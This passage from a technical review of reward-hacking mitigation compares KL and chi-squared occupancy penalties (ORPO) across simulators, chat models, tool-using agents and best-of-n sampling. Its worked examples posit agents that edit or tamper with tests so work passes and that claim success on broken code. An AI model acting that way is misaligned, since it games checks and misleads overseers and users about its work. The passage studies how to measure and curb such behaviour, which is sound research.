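| 0.1σ̃ | 0.995 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55 | 9.16 |
| 0.2σ̃ | 0.98 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −48 | 9.17 |
| 0.5σ̃ | 0.87 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −51 | 8.61 |
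| 1σ̃ | 0 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113 | 7.99 |
| Reference policy | | −2.28 | −12.26 | −73 | 5.86 |

In traffic and the tomato grid, the true reward drops sharply when the coefficient gets too small, and the medians don't fully show where the drop begins. The median traffic score at 0.1σ̃ is −1.35 with a standard deviation of 30, and the median grid score at 0.05σ̃ is 9.04 with a standard deviation of 4.7. These spreads are consistent with two of the five runs collapsing in each case. Excluding these unstable settings, policies trained with the penalty beat the reference policy over a fivefold range of coefficients in traffic and insulin dosing and a tenfold range in the grid.

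Laidlaw and colleagues write that occupancy and chi-squared penalties seem to perform well over a larger range of coefficients than action penalties. This is clear in insulin dosing, where no action penalty worked at any coefficient, but less clear in traffic, where the action KL penalty beat the reference policy at every coefficient from 0.00025 to 0.01, a fortyfold range. Its advantage shrank as the coefficient grew. The widest range for an occupancy penalty is in the tomato grid, where both KL occupancy penalties beat the reference policy at every coefficient from 0.08 to 16, a 200-fold range. The action KL penalty beat the reference policy over an even wider range in that environment, from 0.008 to 16, but with lower scores.

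A designer who always used 0.5σ̃ without knowing the true rewards would have done well in three environments and lost 0.08 in the pandemic simulator, less than the spread across seeds. That is encouraging, but the rule comes from the true rewards of these same four environments, so it would need testing on new ones.

The best coefficients do not agree with the theory. They are 0.2σ̃ in three environments and 0.02σ̃ in the pandemic simulator, and the formula gives these values only if the correlation is at least 0.98. That would be remarkably high for a proxy such as average speed, so the guarantee in Theorem 5.1 probably did not cover the most successful runs.

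The last coefficient in the table, 1σ̃, is large enough for the theorem to protect against reward hacking at any positive correlation. The objective at this coefficient is σ̃ × (G − D) plus a constant, and G can never exceed D, so no policy can score higher than the reference policy. Yet the trained policies moved well away from the reference policy. True reward rose in traffic and the grid but fell sharply in insulin dosing, where the median went from −73 to −113. Training therefore did not find the maximum of the exact objective. Errors in the estimated ratios could explain this, because a large coefficient multiplies them, and PPO may also have stopped short of the maximum.

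In principle, a designer could avoid the problem by measuring G and D for the finished policy and checking whether the bound is above zero for a plausible r. Laidlaw and colleagues mention this test but do not report the bound for any policy they trained. The test would require a better estimate of D than the trimmed one.

The reported scores are somewhat too high because the same five seeds were used to choose the best coefficient and to report its result. This has little effect on the comparison between divergences, because KL had about twice as many coefficients to choose from and still usually did worse.

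### What the simulators made easy

The reference policies and the agent's starting point also help the method. In traffic, insulin dosing and the pandemic, the reference policy imitates a method that already worked, and the agent starts training as a copy of it, so every density ratio is initially 1. A reference policy that rarely did anything useful would leave the agent much less room to improve, because the penalty discourages everything the reference policy seldom does.

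ORPO also needs new experience from the partly trained policy at every iteration. In the insulin simulator, that was 100,000 steps in each of 500 iterations, or 50 million dosing decisions. This is practical in software, where Liu and colleagues measured training times of about seven hours for insulin dosing on a single graphics card, and fourteen for the pandemic. Training on real patients or real traffic would expose people to every bad policy along the way. The experiments therefore support ORPO as a way to train in a simulator whose reward is wrong, but they do not test whether a policy remains safe when the simulator itself is inaccurate.

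### Later tests

Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reran ORPO with its official code and recommended settings as a baseline for their own method. The true rewards they report are below, with traffic and insulin in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 ± 0.17 |
| Insulin | −79.7 | −49.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 |

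The traffic scores are not comparable with the original ones because the reference policy scored −2.28 there, but the results agree in direction in three environments. In the pandemic simulator, ORPO raised the proxy return from −12.01 to −10.61 but lowered the true return, which is reward hacking under Definition 4.2.

Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO with coefficients from the theoretical formula, for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. In the tomato grid, these coefficients lie between 0.021 and 0.05, and all gave true rewards between 0.11 and 0.84, far below the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported true rewards of 8.61 at 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05. Liu and colleagues do not explain the conflict, but say that ORPO would need a search over a wider range of coefficients. In traffic, coefficients that differed by only 4% gave −0.69 and −1.11, one well above the reference policy's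 reward and the other below it. Such large differences between nearly identical settings suggest that ORPO's results vary more between training runs than Laidlaw and colleagues' tables imply.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tested the penalized objective without running the algorithm that optimizes it. In each of four grid worlds, the study compared a safe policy frozen before the flawed reward could affect it, a policy trained on the flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. It then checked whether the objective would rank the policy trained on the true reward first under any penalty coefficient. The coefficient must be small enough for that policy to score above the safe policy and large enough for it to score above the policy trained on the flawed reward, and these requirements can conflict.

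Suppose the safe policy has a proxy return of 0 at a divergence of 0, the good policy has a return of 1 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy has a return of 5 at a divergence of 4. The good policy scores higher than the safe one only if the penalty coefficient is below 1/2, and higher than the hacking one only if the coefficient is above (5 − 1) / (4 − 2) = 2, so no coefficient makes the good policy score highest. If the hacking policy's divergence were 12, any coefficient between 0.4 and 0.5 would.

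With the root chi-squared divergence, a suitable coefficient existed for 60% of seeds in one grid world, 40% in another, 30% in the tomato grid and none in the fourth when policies took the best-looking action apart from occasional random ones. When policies instead chose actions with probabilities based on each action's estimated value, a suitable coefficient existed for all seeds in one grid world and for none in the other three, including the tomato grid.

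These results are less favorable than ORPO's success in the tomato grid, but the set-ups differ. Laidlaw and colleagues used a reference policy that already watered tomatoes well, so the good policy was close to it. The later study also compared only three fixed policies, whereas training on the penalized objective could find a policy between the safe and good ones that improves on the safe one.

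## Language models: single responses, transcripts and tool use

ORPO needs a discriminator because nobody can write down the probability that a policy leads to a given glucose level. Language models are easier to handle because they assign a probability to every token they write, and the text itself records the steps that led to it.

### One prompt, one response

Laidlaw and colleagues treat chat model training as a problem with a discount factor of zero. The trainer draws a prompt, the model writes a response, and the reward model scores the pair. The policy does not affect the prompt, so the occupancy measure of a pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. The prompt's probability cancels in the ratio of two policies' occupancy measures. Every f-divergence between the occupancy measures therefore equals the average, over prompts, of the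 same divergence between the policies' response probabilities (Lemma A.6).

For example, suppose two prompts are equally likely and the reference model gives each of two responses half the time. The trained model changes this split to 80% and 20% on one prompt and leaves it the same on the other. The chi-squared divergence is 0.09 / 0.5 + 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.36 on the changed prompt and 0 on the other, which averages 0.18. The divergence over the four prompt-response pairs is also 0.18, because each pair has a reference share of 0.25 and the trained shares are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25.

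Theorem 5.1 averages over prompts and then takes the square root, which gives √0.18 ≈ 0.42. Taking the root on each prompt and then averaging would give 0.3, which is too low and would make the guarantee look better than it is.

### One token at a time

An engineer can also count each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Small changes could then add up over a long response, as small changes in insulin doses did. Lemma A.7 shows that KL divergence still accounts for these changes if the engineer sums the divergences at each token instead of averaging them. The lemma assumes that the environment is deterministic and exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text satisfies both conditions because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and each text can be reached only by adding its tokens in order.

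In general this sum is only an upper limit on the KL divergence between occupancy measures. When the state is the text so far, the last state contains the whole run and the two quantities are equal:

KL between occupancy measures = the expected value of [KL₀ + γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + …]

The lemma as stated requires one fixed starting state, so it covers only a single prompt. It extends to many prompts because the prompt's probability also cancels.

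Unlike KL divergences, the chi-squared divergences at each token don't add up to the divergence between whole responses. Chi-squared averages the product of the token probability ratios, while KL averages the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the chi-squared divergence between two models is 0.01 at every token of a 500-token response. The KL divergence is then about 0.005 per token, or 2.5 for the response. The chi-squared divergences add up to 5, but the divergence between whole responses is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 144. An engineer who wants a chi-squared penalty therefore has to compute it from the two models' probabilities for the whole response.

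### Random tool outputs cancel

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge once developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tasks that use tools. They reason that many environments are random, which breaks the first condition of Lemma A.7. For example, a search engine may return different results on different days, and a user may reply in many ways.

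However, the proof does not need a deterministic environment if the state is the full transcript: the prompt, everything the model has written, and every tool output and user reply. Tool outputs and user replies depend only on the transcript so far, so their probabilities cancel in the density ratio, as the transition probabilities did for the stopped runs earlier. What remains is the product of the action ratios. The ratio for the action at step i appears in every transcript that reaches step i or goes further, and these have a total weight of

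(1 − γ) × (γⁱ + γⁱ⁺¹ + …) = γⁱ

Averaging under the trained policy gives the same formula as before, so the KL identity survives random tool outputs.

An example with one tool call confirms this. For simplicity, the example omits the discount and compares finished transcripts. An agent runs a test suite, which passes 70% of the time. If a test fails, the reference policy edits the test 1% of the time and otherwise repairs the code, while the trained policy edits the test 10% of the time.

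| Transcript | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Tests fail, agent repairs the code | 0.297 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Tests fail, agent edits the test | 0.003 | 0.03 | 10 |

The KL divergence between the two sets of transcripts is 0.03 × ln 10 + 0.27 × ln 0.909 ≈ 0.043. This equals the action KL divergence after a failure, 0.144, multiplied by the 30% chance that the agent meets a failure.

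The identity also holds when the environment has contents that the transcript doesn't show, such as files the agent never opened, because each possible hidden content has the same probability under both policies given the same transcript. The identity can fail if a designer defines the state as a shortened transcript, such as one that drops old messages to save space. Several histories then lead to the same state, and the occupancy KL can be lower than the sum. The designer can avoid this by using the complete log as the state, even if the model works from a shortened version.

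So action-level KL can still be adequate when a model uses tools. A summed penalty equals the occupancy penalty exactly, and the engineer can compute it from the two models' token probabilities without a discriminator. An averaged penalty becomes too weak as tasks get longer.

### Transcripts or the outside world

The two kinds of divergence differ when the designer measures occupancy over the outside world, such as the files on a disk or the balances in a set of accounts, because many transcripts lead to the same files. Suppose the agent in the example can announce a repair in two ways, which the reference policy uses equally often, while the trained policy uses one of them 90% of the time. This adds 0.27 × 0.368 ≈ 0.099 to the transcript KL, raising it to 0.143. The KL divergence between the distributions over resulting files is still 0.043.

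Unlike the transcript penalty, a penalty on the outside world therefore leaves the agent free to change its wording. This freedom is a better argument for occupancy penalties on tool-using agents than the randomness of tools. But adding up the probabilities of all transcripts that produce the same files makes the calculation depend on the environment's probabilities again, so the engineer needs a discriminator, as in the traffic and insulin simulators.

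The choice also limits which rewards the guarantee covers, since Theorem 5.1 requires both rewards to be functions of the chosen state and action. A reward model that scores the conversation meets this requirement when the state is the transcript. A true reward that depends on hidden files can also meet it if the designer replaces that reward with its average over the possible hidden contents, given the transcript and the action. This replacement does not change any policy's return, and it can only raise the correlation with a proxy computed from the transcript, because it removes variation that cannot be predicted from the transcript.

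When the state is the set of files, a reward that depends on the transcript has no fixed average for each state, because the policy determines which transcripts produce those files. Suppose two agents leave the same broken program, and one reports the failure while the other claims success. The divergence between their files is zero, so a penalty on that divergence does nothing to discourage the lie. A designer who cares what agents tell users has to include the messages in the state.

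### The chat model experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties on the same chat model they had used to check their definition. The 1.4-billion-parameter reference policy and the 70-million-parameter proxy reward model were both trained on data from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing such methods. An 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3 served as the true reward.

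They added the penalty directly to PPO's training loss. For a sampled response with density ratio u, the chi-squared term was λ(u + 1/u − 2) and the KL term was λ(ln u + 1/u − 1). Since 1/u averages 1 under the trained policy, each term averages λ times its divergence. Including 1/u makes the estimate less noisy and puts each term's minimum at u = 1. The formula for λ from Theorem 5.1 does not apply to these coefficients, because this loss penalizes the chi-squared divergence and not its square root.

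The table gives the median true reward and its standard deviation over five seeds. For comparison, the reference policy gets 16.37 and training without a penalty gets 9.16.

| Coefficient | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
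| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

The best scores, 16.94 and 16.81, differ by less than the spread of the KL runs. The penalties differ much more in the range of coefficients that work. Chi-squared beat the reference policy at every coefficient from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while KL beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08. At the highest coefficients both penalties ended slightly below the reference policy, although a strong penalty should keep the model from changing. Those runs count as reward hacking under Definition 4.2, but the label means little when the shortfall is about 0.1 or 0.2.

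The best coefficient for the KL penalty was about 30 times larger than for the other penalty because the two penalties grow differently. The next table shows the results of the formulas above at these coefficients.

| Log of the density ratio | Chi-squared penalty (λ = 0.0008) | KL penalty (λ = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 0.18 |
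| 10 | 17.6 | 0.23 |

The proxy's standard deviation was about 0.8, so the chi-squared penalty is negligible for modest departures and prohibitive once a response is a few thousand times more likely than before. The KL penalty is larger for modest departures but never large enough to rule out an extreme one.

### A reward model in place of the truth

Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' responses with the reference model's, at each penalty's best coefficient.

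| Penalty | Median win rate | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |
| KL | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |

One of the KL runs lost almost nine in ten comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers count it as reward hacking. The 8-billion-parameter reward model barely detected the failure, if these are the same five runs as in the coefficient table. Those runs have a median score of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none scored below about 16.1, which is close to the reference policy's 16.37 and far above the unpenalized runs' 9.16. The two substitutes for human judgment therefore strongly disagree about this run, and GPT-4o-mini may be the one that was wrong.

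The disagreement is a reason to distrust the small differences in this experiment. Developers train both reward models on comparisons between responses, so the two may share mistakes, and the correlation measured between them may be higher than the proxy's correlation with what people want. The large fall of seven points without any penalty does not depend on these details.

Liu and colleagues used the same models and prompts, set r to 0.4, and compared three methods. In this setting, ORPO is a chi-squared penalty and needs no discriminator. Their own Max-Min method maximizes the sharper bound of their Theorem 1. The third method, an ensemble, averages five proxy reward models trained with different random seeds.

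| Policy | True reward | Proxy gain in standard deviations | Worst-case true gain for r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 15.97 | 0 | 0 |
| ORPO | 16.51 ± 0.07 | 0.63 | −1.84 |
| Max-Min | 16.32 ± 0.06 | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Ensemble | 16.12 ± 0.08 | | |

The reference policy scored 15.97 in this study and 16.37 in the earlier one. That gap is about as large as the improvements both groups report, so comparisons are reliable only within one study. ORPO had a higher true reward than Max-Min, but Max-Min did far better in the worst case.

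Solving the worst-case formula for how far each policy moved from the reference policy gives a chi-squared divergence of about 5.6 for ORPO and 0.9 for Max-Min, so Max-Min gained more proxy reward while moving much less. Max-Min's ratio G/D is 0.87, just short of the 0.92 required when r = 0.4. If the correlation were 0.5, the bound would guarantee that its true reward had risen. Liu and colleagues did not include a KL penalty, so their results don't show whether KL or chi-squared is the better choice.

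### Hacking without training

A developer can also optimize a proxy without changing the model, for example with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, the true reward inevitably rises and then declines as selection gets stricter. The paper also gives an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing how strictly to select. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, as n increases in standard best-of-n sampling. When its method marks down uncertain responses during selection, an approach called pessimism, accuracy keeps improving as n grows.

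Definition 4.2 applies unchanged to best-of-n sampling, because best-of-n is itself a policy and the unfiltered model is its reference. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 69.9% of the time, and writes something worthless that the reward model scores highest 0.1% of the time. If the proxy rewards for these outcomes are 1, 0 and 2, and the true reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, the correlation under the unfiltered model is 0.99. Best-of-n gives a correct answer unless at least one of the n samples is worthless or all of them are wrong, so its accuracy is 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ.

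| Samples n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 76% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 14% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 16 and falls below the reference policy's 30% at n = 1,204. Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking begins only at that point, although a developer would want to stop much sooner. Because the proxy reward keeps rising, finding the peak requires some evidence about the true reward, such as a small set of human-checked answers.

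The guarantee gives a cautious rule for when to stop increasing n in best-of-n sampling, and the rule needs only the correlation. If no two responses tie, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n equals the upper limit given earlier, (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). If the proxy rewards are also normally distributed, the proxy gain is the average of the largest of n draws, which is 1.54 standard deviations for n = 10. Putting the divergence, the proxy gain and the correlation into the guarantee gives the largest n it covers.

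| Correlation r | Largest certified n |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 11 |
| 0.9 | Between 50 and 60 |

r should be the correlation among responses to the same prompt, since selection is only among those responses. The rule can be much stricter than necessary. If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, the true gain would be r times the proxy gain and would never fall. It can fall only if the proxy becomes inaccurate at the top of its range.

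### Tasks the reference model cannot do

In early 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues described the KL penalty as the standard way to train chat models on a learned reward. In that setting, the reference model already writes good answers some of the time, and training makes them more common. Developers also train models to reason through harder problems or act as agents, where the reference model almost never succeeds. A penalty based on density ratios then discourages new skills as well as exploits.

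Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training raises this to one half. The KL divergence is about 6.2, so the penalty is about 0.16 with the best KL coefficient from the chat experiment. The chi-squared divergence is about 250,000, so the penalty is 200 with the best chi-squared coefficient. If a solution is worth 1, learning the skill is still worthwhile under the KL penalty but not under the chi-squared penalty. The same property that made chi-squared safer in the chat experiment prevents the model from learning a useful skill here.

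Theorem 5.1 itself imposes a smaller penalty, because it scales the penalty to the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. If the proxy is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, that standard deviation is 0.001. With r = 0.7, the penalty on the root divergence is then 0.001 × 0.71 × 500 ≈ 0.36, which is less than the gain of 0.5. But no developer could measure the standard deviation or the correlation from a model that succeeds so rarely.

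The threshold in Definition 4.2 can also miss cheating when the trained model is more capable than the reference model. Suppose a reference model solves 1% of a set of programming tasks and honestly fails the rest, while the trained model solves 40% and passes the other 60% by tampering with the tests. If the true reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, the true return rises from 0.01 to 0.40, so the definition does not count this as reward hacking, even though most people would. If each tampered task instead receives a true reward of −c, the trained model's return is 0.4 − 0.6c, which is below 0.01 when c is above 0.65. A designer who wants the definition to cover such cases therefore has to decide how much worse a false success is than an admitted failure.

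Another option is to replace the reference policy as models improve. Suppose an intermediate version solves 40% of the tasks and cheats on 5%. If it becomes the new reference, a later version that solves 35% and cheats on 60% counts as reward hacking even with c = 0, although it is far better than the original reference. The correlation also shows whether the new reference is reliable. If the proxy is passing the tests and the true reward is solving the task, r is 0.90 for a reference that solves 40% and cheats on 5%, and 0.67 for one that solves 40% and cheats on 20%. To measure r, someone has to inspect a sample of the runs that passed, because the test results look the same whether the model solved the task or cheated.
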